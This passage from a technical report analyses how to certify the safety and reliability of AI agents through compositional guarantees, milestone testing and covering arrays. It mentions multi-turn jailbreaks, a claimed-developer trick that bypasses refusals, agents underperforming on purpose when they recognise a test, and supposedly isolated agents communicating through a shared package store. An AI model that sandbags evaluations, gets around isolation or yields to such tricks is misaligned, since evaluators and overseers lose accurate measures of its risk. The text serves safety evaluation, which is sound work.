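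Spera claims that even deciding whether a given set belongs on this list is computationally hard. But the definition suggests an easy test, computing the set's closure and then recomputing it with each capability left out in turn. The length of the list is a more serious obstacle. If a forbidden outcome has 20 stages and an agent can get through each in either of two ways, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets.

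In practice, the main difficulty is knowing the rules. Somebody has to realize that an agent that can both change bank details and pay invoices can divert money, and a capable agent may find combinations that nobody has listed.

### How common are AND-rules?

Spera looked for AND-rules in 900 examples of tool use from two public benchmarks. They appeared in 47.4% of the ToolBench examples and 36.5% of the TaskBench examples, or 42.6% overall. The paper describes two other benchmarks, but their results are pending. For ToolBench, software inferred the dependencies, and Spera acknowledges that the software may have counted too many or too few.

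These are ordinary dependencies between tools. In the paper's travel example, an agent can book a flight only once it has both a price and a visa check. The count therefore shows that the dependencies needed for the failure are common, but it doesn't measure how often safe agents become unsafe together.

The Datalog paper makes this less clear. It gives the same 42.6% as a share of sessions at a telecom company, and it describes 38.2% as the share of AND-rule cases in which two safe sets of capabilities produced a forbidden one. In the first paper, 38.2% is how often a simple planner started a step before all its preconditions were met. This scheduling error need not involve anything forbidden. Neither paper measures how often the failure in the theorem happens.

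### Rules that every step preserves

The simplest guarantee that composes is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves from every permitted state. It therefore holds after every step, however long the task. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019) note in *Assurance of System Safety*, a survey of safety engineering methods, that safety specifications typically include invariants that keep a system within a safe region.

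The guarantee must hold "from every permitted state", including states partway through a purchase. Suppose the company's payment software refuses any single unapproved payment above $1,000. It would allow both of the $600 payments in the earlier example. The first leaves the purchase within the limit, which is a permitted state, but the second then takes the purchase over the limit. A tester who begins every test with a new purchase will miss the second payment's violation.

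The company can fix this by having the software keep a running total for each purchase and refuse any unapproved payment that would take the total above $1,000. The rule then holds for any number of payments, whatever the language model does, as long as every payment goes through the software and the software recognizes which invoices belong to the same purchase.

An invariant can't guarantee that the work gets done. An assistant that never pays anyone stays within the spending limit. In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually does. To show that the assistant will finish a batch of invoices, the company needs a different argument, for example that every step reduces the number of unpaid invoices.

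### Contracts between parts

Often a guarantee on one part holds only if other parts work correctly. Engineers write this kind of guarantee as a contract, which states what the part guarantees and what it assumes. The rule step's contract might be that it holds every payment above the limit, assuming it receives the correct amount. Contracts compose if the other parts, or the outside world, meet each part's assumptions. If the reading step guarantees correct amounts only for printed invoices, the two contracts together cover only printed invoices, and somebody has to keep the handwritten ones out.

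Circular assumptions can make a set of contracts worthless. Suppose a reviewing agent guarantees to flag fake invoices, assuming that the paying agent sends it every invoice. The paying agent guarantees to send every invoice, assuming that the reviewer flags the fakes. If both agents stop doing this, neither has broken its contract, because each guarantee applied only if the other agent did its part.

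The usual remedy is to make each agent's guarantee at a given step depend only on what the other did at earlier steps. If both start out correctly, neither can be the first to violate its guarantee, so both guarantees hold throughout.

### Privacy losses that add up

Disclosures that are harmless separately can reveal private information when combined. For example, a company publishes the total salary of its 100 employees, and later the total for everyone except Ann. Neither figure reveals what any one person earns, but the difference between them is Ann's salary.

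Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits this kind of leak by adding random noise to published results. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of the data that differ in one person's record. An analysis $M$ has a privacy loss of at most $\varepsilon$ if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)$$

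With a small $\varepsilon$, the results look nearly the same whatever Ann's record contains, so they reveal little about her.

Now suppose the company runs $k$ such analyses, each with fresh noise. Changing one record multiplies the probability of any particular series of results by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ for each analysis, or $e^{k\varepsilon}$ in all, so the total loss is at most $k\varepsilon$. A hundred analyses with a loss of 0.01 each have a total loss of at most 1. This is true even if someone chooses each analysis after seeing the earlier results, because the limit on each analysis holds whatever those results were.

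Adding the losses often overstates the total when there are many analyses. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010 that the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of analyses, if one accepts a tiny probability that the limit fails. For 10,000 analyses with a loss of 0.01 each, the simple sum is 100, which offers practically no protection. Their formula gives a limit of about 6.3 if that probability is set at one in a million.

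A company can use these results to set a privacy budget and stop when the budget runs out. But it has to count every analysis of the data. If two departments each keep to a budget of 1 without knowing about the other, the true limit is 2.

### Security that survives combination

Cryptographers learned to design for combination after some of their definitions failed. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a claim, such as that they know a password, without revealing anything else. In 1990 Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk showed that protocols meeting the original definition could leak information when run one after another. Stronger definitions fixed this, but protocols that met them could still leak when run at the same time.

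A simplified protocol shows how a secret can be safe in a single run but not in two runs at once. Only the prover can answer certain questions. In each run, a visitor may either ask the prover one of these questions or be asked one, and the prover reveals the secret to any visitor who answers correctly. The secret is safe in a single run because the visitor can't answer. But a visitor who starts two runs at once can receive a question in the first, ask the prover the same question in the second, and use the answer to get the secret in the first.

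Universal composability, which Ran Canetti published in 2001, is a definition of security that accounts for protocols being combined. It compares the real protocol with an ideal version in which a trusted party does the job. The protocol counts as secure only if no surrounding program can distinguish the two, even if it chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and runs other protocols at the same time. A larger system that is proved secure with the trusted party therefore stays secure when the real protocol replaces that party.

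Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved, also in 2001, that this definition is so demanding that some basic tasks can't meet it unless the participants already share some trusted information. One of these tasks is commitment, the digital equivalent of putting a message in a sealed envelope. A safety test of a language model, by comparison, covers a limited number of surroundings and provides no guarantee about the rest.

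### A safety rate that holds from every state

Language models seldom keep a rule with certainty, but the argument for invariants also works with probabilities. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, apply it to a user who tries to talk a model into giving harmful answers. The state of a conversation is everything so far that affects what happens next. For each safe state, take the probability that the next turn is also safe when the user sends the worst message allowed. Let $p$ be the lowest of these probabilities over all safe states. Then

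$$P(\text{all } k \text{ turns safe})=\prod_{t=1}^{k}P(\text{turn } t \text{ safe}\mid\text{earlier turns safe})\ \ge\ p^k$$

This doesn't require the steps to be independent, although it looks like the formula for independent steps. Earlier turns may make later ones riskier, but each factor is still at least $p$, because $p$ covers every safe state, however the conversation got there. The definition of $p$ thus includes the transport assumption.

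Like the success rate over many steps, the bound falls quickly. If $p$ is 95%, the bound for 20 turns is 36%. No better bound can be derived from $p$ alone, because some systems have independent turns that are each safe with probability exactly $p$.

Liu and colleagues get higher bounds by sorting conversations into groups with similar text, called modes, and giving each mode its own safety rate. Suppose a turn is safe with probability at least 90% in one risky mode and at least 99% in all the others. If a conversation of 20 turns can spend at most three of them in the risky mode, all 20 are safe with probability at least $0.99^{17}\times0.9^3$, or 61%. Using the 90% rate for every turn would give a bound of $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. The higher bound depends on the three-turn limit, and it drops back to 12% if the user can keep the conversation in the risky mode.

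The last column of the table shows how often the six tested models stayed safe when a scripted user moved step by step from innocent questions to a harmful request.

| Model | Turns | Bound from $p^k$ | Improved bound | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 42% | 51% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 18% | 28% | 58% |
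| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5 | 29% | 36% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 20 | 1% | 2% | 22% |

Even the improved bounds are too low to reassure a company, and the models are old. The guarantee also covers only a user who changes up to five characters in an expected message, not one who rephrases a request or builds up to it over several turns. The observed rates are above the bounds, but a cleverer attacker might lower them.

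Some of the reported improvement is also doubtful. Besides modes, Liu and colleagues use a property they call safety persistence, which means that from any safe state, the next turn is safe and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region with probability at least $\beta$. They say $\beta^k$ is a better bound than $p^k$ when $\beta$ is larger than $p$. But staying safe and keeping that distance can't be more likely than just staying safe, so the best possible $\beta$ is never larger than $p$. For LLaMA-2 they put $\beta$ at 79% and $p$ at 78%, but that difference can only come from how they estimated them, so any real gain must come from the modes.

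### Why an average over test prompts is not enough

Suppose a model responds safely to 995 of 1,000 test prompts. That 99.5% is an average over the prompts, while $p$ is the rate in the worst safe state, so we can't set $p$ at 99.5% and conclude that 20 turns will all be safe at least 90% of the time. The failures may all fall under one rare condition, as with the invoices above the approval limit. If the model always complies when the user claims to work for its developer, $p$ is zero, and any user who discovers the trick will succeed. The model's own replies can also lead it into states that the test prompts never covered.

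Liu and colleagues only partly avoid this problem. They estimate persistence from 100 sampled pairs of states and messages in each mode, which gives the mode's average rate, not the rate in its worst state. They also formed the modes from harmless conversations and acknowledge that the modes may not cover the states an attack reaches. Their figures are therefore better read as estimates than as guaranteed minimums.

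A company can make the worst case easier to find by reducing the number of possible states. The invoice assistant could start each invoice with a fresh context that contains only the policy and that invoice, as in the million-step puzzle, where each model call received almost none of the history. The tester would still have to cover many kinds of invoice, but not every history that might precede them. The assistant would not have earlier invoices for the same purchase in its context, so the payment software would have to keep the running total.

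### Accidents in which every part works

All of these guarantees assume that what each part must do has been specified correctly. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents happen because it hasn't been. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable parts is still unsafe if it has accidents. When a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes may have worked as designed. Gleirscher and Kugele describe a robot that could kill someone without any component failing, because it has no function for stopping early when something moves into its path.

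Leveson's book discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The port's loading ramp could not reach one of the ship's decks at high tide, so the crew had filled the forward tanks with water to lower the bow. The first officer, who normally stayed to see the bow doors close, left early to keep to the schedule. The crew member responsible for closing the doors was asleep, and the captain could not see them and had no indicator light. Water came in through the open doors and spread across the car deck, which had no dividers. A sister ship had once sailed the same route with its doors open and arrived safely.

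According to Leveson, the people who planned the ship, the harbor and the timetable each made sensible decisions with the information they had, but didn't know how those decisions affected the others'. Leaving the doors open was a failure, so this is not a pure example of an accident in which nothing failed. But nobody examining the decisions one at a time could have learned that this failure would sink the ship.

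Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its components. Requirements on the parts are still useful if engineers derive them from the accident they want to prevent. For the two payment agents, they would start from the danger of money going to a criminal's account and might require a manager to approve the first payment after any change of bank details. Testing either agent separately would not show that this rule is needed. Gleirscher and Kugele found a lack of research on how to break system safety down into such requirements on the parts.

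Engineers can also reduce the number of ways parts affect each other. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) attribute the safety of air traffic control to deliberate separation. Controllers work in separate sectors and hand aircraft over under strict rules, and the aircraft fly far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. But an extra safeguard can create a new interaction. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

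Separation protects a system only if its parts are actually separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had been communicating through a shared store of software packages that was not designed to keep its users apart.

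## How much testing of single steps would certify a long task?

A developer may want to show that an AI agent can almost never complete a certain dangerous task, or a company may want to show that its assistant will almost never fail at a useful one. Both need a certificate that states a bound on the risk of the whole task, the level of confidence in that bound, and the assumptions behind it. Testing the stages separately doesn't reduce the number of tests needed for the useful task. For the dangerous task, it can cut the number from tens of thousands to a few dozen, but only under an assumption that these tests can't check.

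### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose an event has probability $q$ on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it never happens in $n$ trials is $(1-q)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, a tester who has seen no events can reject this value of $q$ with 95% confidence. The largest value that the tester can't reject is

$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without an event, the event's rate could still be 3/300, or 1%.

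Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials. In their example, up to 31% of patients who start on a certain dose of a cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients also take a protective drug and none of them loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the protective drug is below 31%. That may justify a larger trial, but Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

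To show that an assistant fails at most once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. The tester needs the same number of runs without a success to show that an agent completes a dangerous task at most once in 10,000 tries.

### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a method that requires less testing in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Among other things, they wanted to know how likely a model was to complete tasks that would help it spread copies of itself, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

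They first divided each task into milestones that the agent has to pass in order. For the wallet, it must download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. They then ran the agent several times from each milestone, starting from a state prepared as if it had already passed the earlier ones. Finally, they combined the results, in the simplest case by multiplying the success rates.

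In one task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues concluded, with 97.5% probability, that the chance of completing the task in one run was below 1 in 2,700. They used 40 short runs for each model, while supporting the same limit with full runs would take about 10,000 failures.

The method also tests the later stages, which an agent may never reach in a full run. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents doing security work, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing something it had set up earlier in the task, but in most of the failed runs the model had never set it up. The final success rate therefore could not measure how well it would do at the later stage.

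### More precise, but often too low

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examines how accurate these estimates are. It shows that using milestones almost always reduces their variance, which is how much the estimates would change if someone repeated the tests.

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the task 0.25% of the time. In 100 full runs, the tester has a 78% chance of seeing no successes, and the typical error in the estimated completion rate is 0.5 percentage points, twice the rate itself. The tester could instead make 100 attempts at each milestone, which take about as much effort in total because each attempt covers only part of the task. Multiplying the two measured pass rates then gives an estimate with a typical error of 0.16 percentage points.

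Højmark and colleagues then compared the two methods on ten tasks, most of them from GAIA. They chose tasks in which each step uses the result of the one before, which should suit the milestone method. They ran GPT-4o 100 times on each full task and 100 times at each milestone, using GPT-3.5 instead on easier tasks.

The true success rate lay within the method's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks when a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order. When every run with the right final answer counted as a success, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method's estimates were consistently too low.

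The method misses successes that don't follow the tester's planned milestones, so its estimate can be too low. For a dangerous task, that is worse than an estimate that is too high. An agent can fill in a crossword in any order, fix a program's bugs in a different order from the one planned, or skip a milestone and guess. Højmark and colleagues expect this bias to grow as tasks become more complex, because a fixed list of milestones will cover fewer of the possible solutions.

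The prepared states can also distort the result. On the one task where the method failed even under the strict grading, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Starting the second milestone from those solutions gave an estimate below the true rate of about 1%, while starting it from a human-written solution gave 4.3%.

Phuong and colleagues had another method for milestones that an agent never passes. An expert looks through several actions that the model proposes and picks the first useful one. If the expert picks the $i$-th proposal, the method multiplies the estimate by $1/(i(i+1))$. The factor is one half even when the first proposal is useful, so ten such steps would reduce the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were even further below the true rates and had little correlation with them.

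### What does a failed attempt erase?

A deployed agent may try many times, so a limit on its chance of success in one run is not enough. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out what one can conclude about a series of attempts from a record with no successes (a "clean sheet"). The answer depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

If the defenders notice every failure in a four-stage attack and shut the agent out, it has to start again from the first stage each time. If the agent keeps the passwords it has already stolen, it loses only the failed attempt.

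In their model, the agent must pass $k$ milestones in order and has $B$ attempts in total, each a single try at one milestone. A success moves it to the next milestone, and a failure returns it to its last checkpoint. Let $p_i$ be its success rate at milestone $i$.

If a failure erases everything, the agent needs $k$ successes in a row. This run of successes can end on attempt $k$, on attempt $k+1$ and so on up to attempt $B$, so there are $B-k+1$ possible positions for it. The successes occur in any one position with probability at most $p_1p_2\cdots p_k$, so the union bound gives

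$$P(\text{completion})\le (B-k+1)\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k$$

If a failure erases nothing, the successes can fall on any $k$ of the $B$ attempts, and the limit becomes

$$P(\text{completion})\le \binom{B}{k}\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k$$

When only some milestones have checkpoints, the number of positions falls between two limits. The table shows these limits for an agent that has 100 attempts and passes each of four milestones 1% of the time.

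| What a failure erases | Possible positions of the successes | Upper limit on completion |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Progress since a checkpoint halfway | 4,753 | 1 in 21,000 |
| Nothing | 3,921,225 | 1 in 26 |

The last limit is somewhat too high, because the union bound counts some outcomes more than once. The true figure is about 1 in 54. Still, the same agent is nearly 20,000 times as likely to complete the task if it keeps its progress.

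### From forty failures to a number of attempts

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to the two Gemini models' record of ten failures at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

They first reject every set of success rates that would have produced 40 failures less than 2.5% of the time. Among the sets that remain, the product of the four rates is highest when each rate is 8.8%, since $0.912^{40}$ is about 2.5%. The product is then about 1 in 16,600. (Phuong and colleagues' limit of 1 in 2,700 is a different kind of statement, because they started by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.)

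If a failure erases all progress, the limit stays within 1% only while the number of positions, $B-3$, is at most 166, so the record certifies 169 attempts. An exhaustive computer search raises this to 185 because it avoids the union bound's counting of overlapping events more than once. If the agent keeps its progress, the same 40 failures certify only 10 attempts.

Additional testing helps much more if a failure erases all the agent's progress than if the agent keeps its progress. With 20 failures at each milestone instead of ten, the record certifies 2,427 attempts if progress is erased and 19 if it is kept. With 40 failures at each, it certifies 37,061 and 37 attempts, respectively. Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the highest success rate they can't rule out. If the agent needs four successes in a row, halving the rate at each milestone makes such a run about 16 times less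 likely, so the agent can have about 16 times as many attempts. If it keeps its progress, halving its success rates only doubles the number of attempts it needs.

Certifying a long series of attempts can require an impractical amount of testing. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at four milestones, a tester needs about 1,200 failures if all progress is lost between attempts and about 16 million if none is.

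The tester should also put the tests where they are most informative. Suppose a checkpoint leaves one milestone by itself and three in an unbroken stretch. With enough attempts, the agent will almost certainly get past the single milestone, so failures there are weak evidence about the final risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that when the risk is small and the agent has very many attempts, the plan that needs the fewest tests divides nearly all of them equally among the other three milestones.

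### The assumption that milestone tests cannot check

These limits hold only if every attempt counts toward the total, the agent passes the milestones in order with no way around them, and each failure sets the agent back as far as it does in the model. Højmark and colleagues' results show how easily an agent can break the second condition by taking another route.

The third condition is the transport assumption. Here it means that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than when it starts from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. That history includes the agent's memory, the state of the software around it and any help from users.

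A limit on the average rate isn't enough, because of the hidden cause described earlier. For example, if a flaw is present in a share $r$ of targets and alone decides whether attempts succeed, the agent passes two milestones with probability $r$, not $r^2$.

No number of milestone tests on fresh targets can show whether the milestones share a hidden cause or are independent. The agent passes each test with probability $r$ in both cases, so the test results have the same probabilities even though the risks differ. To tell the two cases apart, a tester must let the agent continue from a milestone it has passed itself, for example by running whole attacks on a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests.

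The hidden cause also weakens the bound from the 40 failures. They rule out only values of $r$ above 8.8%, so a single run through all four milestones could succeed up to 8.8% of the time, rather than at most once in 16,600. Forty failed full runs would give the same bound, so milestones reduce the testing needed only if the transport assumption holds.

The assumption also fails if an agent recognizes the prepared state as a test and does worse on purpose. Even moderate errors in the rates matter, because they multiply. If the agent were three times as likely to pass each of the four milestones in the real task as in the tests, it would be 81 times as likely to pass them all in a row, and the chance of that would rise from 1 in 16,600 to about 1 in 200.

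This is a strong reason to aim for a risk far below the acceptable level. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, says that developers must show a large margin of safety when they argue that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe. One reason it gives is that someone may make a model more capable after its release by improving the software around it.

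### Certifying that a long task will succeed

Suppose a company wants to certify a useful task of 1,000 steps, in which any failed step ruins the result. It tests every step 300 times and sees no failures.

If 1,000 steps each get through 300 trials without a failure, they can't all have a 1% failure rate. Any one of them could, since a step that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. But 1,000 such steps would practically never all pass. This matters because a task made up of 1,000 steps that each fail 1% of the time would almost never succeed.

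To get an exact limit, let step $i$ fail with probability $q_i$, and let $n$ be the number of trials of each step. Since $1-q$ is never more than $e^{-q}$, the chance of a clean record on all $m$ steps is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-q_i)^n\ \le\ e^{-n(q_1+\cdots+q_m)}\ \le\ e^{-nQ}$$

Here $Q$ is the probability that the whole task fails. By the union bound, $Q$ is at most the sum of the $q_i$. If $Q$ were more than $3/n$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials of every step would be below 5%. If the company runs 300 trials of every step and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the whole task succeeds at least 99% of the time.

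But 300 clean full runs also certify 99% success, and they contain 300,000 steps, the same number as 300 separate trials of each of the 1,000 steps. Testing the steps separately therefore saves the company no testing. The same step tests can't give a better limit, because all the risk might lie in a single step. Only the 300 trials of that step would then be relevant, and they would prove as much as 300 full runs.

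If all the steps are of the same kind, such as reading 1,000 account numbers, the company can pool its tests. But it then has to show that the assistant misreads at most one number in 100,000, which again takes 300,000 trials without an error.

For a task with four stages, the numbers at 95% confidence are:

| What the tester wants to show | Full runs needed | Trials needed of each stage |
|---|---|---|
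| An agent completes a dangerous task at most once in 10,000 runs | About 30,000 | 8 |
| An assistant fails a useful task at most once in 10,000 runs | About 30,000 | About 30,000 |

In the first row, eight failures at each stage mean that the four success rates can't all be above about 9%, and four rates of 9% multiply to less than 1 in 10,000. In the second row, small failure rates add up across the stages, and one bad stage is enough to ruin the task, so every stage needs as much evidence as the whole task.

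### Where should the tests go?

Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, prove a general version of the reliability result for software made of several components. If the failure of any one component makes the system fail, the upper limit on the system's probability of failure is $3/n$ at 95% confidence, where $n$ is the number of tests of the least-tested component. If the company tests 999 steps 1,000 times each but one step only 30 times, it can certify only 90% success.

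Backups change the best way to divide the tests. Suppose a payment goes wrong if the assistant fills in the form incorrectly, or if two separate fraud checks both miss a fake invoice. Even if the two checks always fail together, their tests can be added together, because a test of either check could reveal the shared failure. With 3,000 tests divided equally among the form and the two checks, the company can certify a failure rate of at most 0.3%. With 1,500 tests of the form and 750 of each check, it can certify at most 0.2%. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) gives a method for finding the best division for any arrangement of components.

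This rule for backups also explains why milestones don't reduce the testing needed when the outcomes may share a hidden cause. An agent completes a dangerous task only if it passes every milestone, just as a group of backups fails only if every backup fails. Without an assumption that limits how the outcomes depend on each other, only the total number of tests matters.

### Do the rates hold inside a useful task?

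The reliability certificate needs only a weaker form of the transport assumption, that each step's average failure rate is no higher in the real task than in the tests. This is enough because the union bound uses only those averages. The certificate still holds if a hidden cause makes several steps fail together, because failures that occur together ruin fewer tasks than the same number spread across different tasks.

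Even this weaker assumption may be false for AI agents. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tested coding agents on the same tasks from a clean start and from states that contained earlier work. When an agent had completed a task from a clean start, it still failed 62–81% of the time from the states with earlier work. Of the three agents in this comparison, the two that did best from a clean start had the highest rates of this kind of failure.

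Some of these failures would have happened anyway, because an agent that solves a task half the time will sometimes pass the clean test by luck and then fail the next attempt from any state. But if agents generally do worse in the states where these failures occurred, tests from clean prepared states overestimate how well agents will do useful work. The same tests would also overestimate how well agents can do dangerous tasks, which is safer than underestimating it.

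In other cases, success rates carry over fairly well. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) compared two versions of a small model on household tasks in a text game. One was trained on demonstrations, and the other was trained further with reinforcement learning. They let one version act until it was two actions from success, copied that state, and had each version try to finish from it.

The version trained with reinforcement learning was better both at reaching nearly finished states and at finishing from them. Its advantage in finishing raised its success rate more when it had also done the earlier part of the task, mainly because it reached a nearly finished state more often. Liu and Qian could predict most of this difference by measuring the rates of reaching and finishing separately and multiplying them, with the finishing rates taken from other states. But these states were two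 actions from the end of a household game, so how the model had reached them could have little effect on whether it finished.

A company can avoid relying on clean states by starting each step test from a state that the assistant reached itself. But to collect 300 such states for step 1,000, it has to run the assistant through the first 999 steps 300 times, which is almost 300 full runs.

### How far can clean testing go?

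Engineers have certified critical software in this way. Before the computerized protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England went into service, testers put the final version through 5,000 simulated emergencies. Passing that many tests without a failure would show, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

According to Bishop and Povyakalo, such tests assume that the test cases occur as often as they would in use, that the runs are independent, and that the testers notice every failure. The protection system fits these assumptions well, because it resets after each emergency and the right response is nearly always to shut down the reactor. An office assistant fits them less well, because its earlier steps affect its next one and its mistakes can look like good work.

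The tests must also produce no failures. If one of the 300 full runs fails, the company can't leave it out. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs to certify 99% success, and the company has to choose that plan in advance. If the developer changes the model to fix the problem, the earlier runs tested a different system.

To have a good chance of passing, the system must fail much less often than the rate being certified. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance. Many agents fail far more often than this. On *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of administrative work in healthcare, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of the subtasks but only 51.9% of the whole tasks in one of its best setups.

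This kind of testing cannot establish very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no other evidence should give it only a one-half chance of running for the same time again without failing. Regulators often require critical systems on airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, so testing alone would have to last for about a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini also considered using the reliability of a program's parts as further evidence, but such a calculation assumes that the parts interact as the designer planned, and design errors can make that assumption false.

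## How can combinations be tested when there are too many of them?

Ten on-off factors, such as whether an invoice is above the approval limit and whether it arrived as a photograph, make $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations. Thirty make more than a billion. Nobody can test an AI agent on all of them, but a tester can choose a few combinations that together include every pair of settings. Testers can also run the agent on whole tasks, but this is slower and often leaves them unsure which step caused a failure.

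### Covering every pair

Suppose the company worries about three factors, which make eight combinations. Four tests are enough to include every pair of settings:

| Test | Above the limit | Supplier says it's urgent | New bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. If the assistant skips the approval step whenever an invoice is both urgent and above the limit, test 4 will reveal it. But no test has all three features, so the tester would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

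Software engineers call such a table a covering array. Six tests are enough for ten factors. In the first test, all the factors are off. The tester turns each factor on in three of the other five tests, choosing a different three for each factor. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five, one for each factor.

The six tests cover every pair of settings for any two factors. Both factors are off in the first test. Each is on in three of the other five tests, and two groups of three out of five must overlap, so both are on in at least one test. Because the two groups differ but are the same size, each factor is also on in some test where the other is off. The same method covers every pair of settings among 30 factors in eight tests, because there are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, enough to give each factor a different group.

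According to NIST, the US standards institute, mathematicians know the smallest number of tests that covers all pairs of on-off factors, but generally not the number for larger groups or for factors with more settings. Larger groups also need more tests. In a 2019 tutorial, SBA Research, an Austrian research center, counts 120 groups of three among ten factors, and about a dozen tests cover every combination of settings within those groups.

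With a language model, the tester must also repeat each test. If a pair of settings makes the assistant fail 10% of the time, the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Six tests then require 174 runs, compared with almost 30,000 for all 1,024 combinations. Each test contains 45 pairs, so to find which one caused a failure, the tester can change one factor at a time and see when the failure disappears.

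Ordinary test suites can leave large gaps. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* includes a conventionally designed test suite for spacecraft control software. The suite covered 94% of the possible combinations of settings for two factors, but only 54% for five factors.

### Do most failures need only a few factors?

Covering arrays are useful if most failures depend on a few factors. NIST researchers examined software failures in many fields, including 15 years of medical device recalls. They found that one or two factors were enough to cause most failures, and that progressively fewer needed three or more. In a typical two-factor failure, a program fails only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, nobody has found a failure that needed more than six factors, so covering every group of five or six factors would be almost as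 good as testing everything.

NIST called the evidence "certainly not conclusive" in an earlier summary of six studies. Engineers may also overlook failures with many causes, because these are rare and hard to reproduce.

There seems to be no comparable count for language models, and the pattern could well be different. A fault in an ordinary program is often a line of code that handles two or three conditions wrongly, but a language model has no such lines, and any word in its prompt can affect its answer. Models also follow each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grows, as described earlier, and no particular pair of instructions causes this. The six-test array above would be poor at finding such a problem, because none of its tests has more than six of the ten factors on. A tester should at least add a test with all ten on.

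Some agent failures depend on a few factors. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks in five harnesses, the scaffolds that let a model act. In the Claude Code harness, Muse Wonder Full failed every criterion in 18.9% of its attempts, probably because it left no finished work. This almost never happened with Muse Wonder Full in the other four harnesses, or with most other models in Claude Code. A tester who ran each model in only one harness could easily have missed the problem. Koc and colleagues can't tell whether the agent, the harness or the computing infrastructure was at fault.

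Other results depend on three factors. For example, the effect of raising reasoning effort depends on both the model and the harness. Going from the lowest effort setting to the highest lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's success rate from 61% to 46% in the harness Pi but raised it from 61% to 64% in Codex. The same change raised GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in Pi from 49% to 70%.

The choice of harness affects individual models more than the averages show. Averaged over models, the best and worst harnesses differ by only 2.5 percentage points. For the median model, the gap is 8.3 points, although chance alone would typically produce a gap of about four. These examples show that failures caused by a combination of a few factors occur in agents, but not that such failures are typical.

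### Testing related cases together

A large random sample can still contain hardly any cases that are related to each other. Suppose the company has thousands of suppliers, and the assistant misreads every invoice from 10% of them and none from the rest. If a tester picks 100 invoices from 100 different suppliers, about ten will fail. About ten would also fail if every invoice independently had a 10% chance of failing.

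Now suppose the tester picks two invoices from each of 50 suppliers. The sample is still 100 invoices, but both invoices will fail for about five of the suppliers. If failures were independent, the tester would expect both to fail for only one supplier in 100, so the sample is large enough to reveal the dependence.

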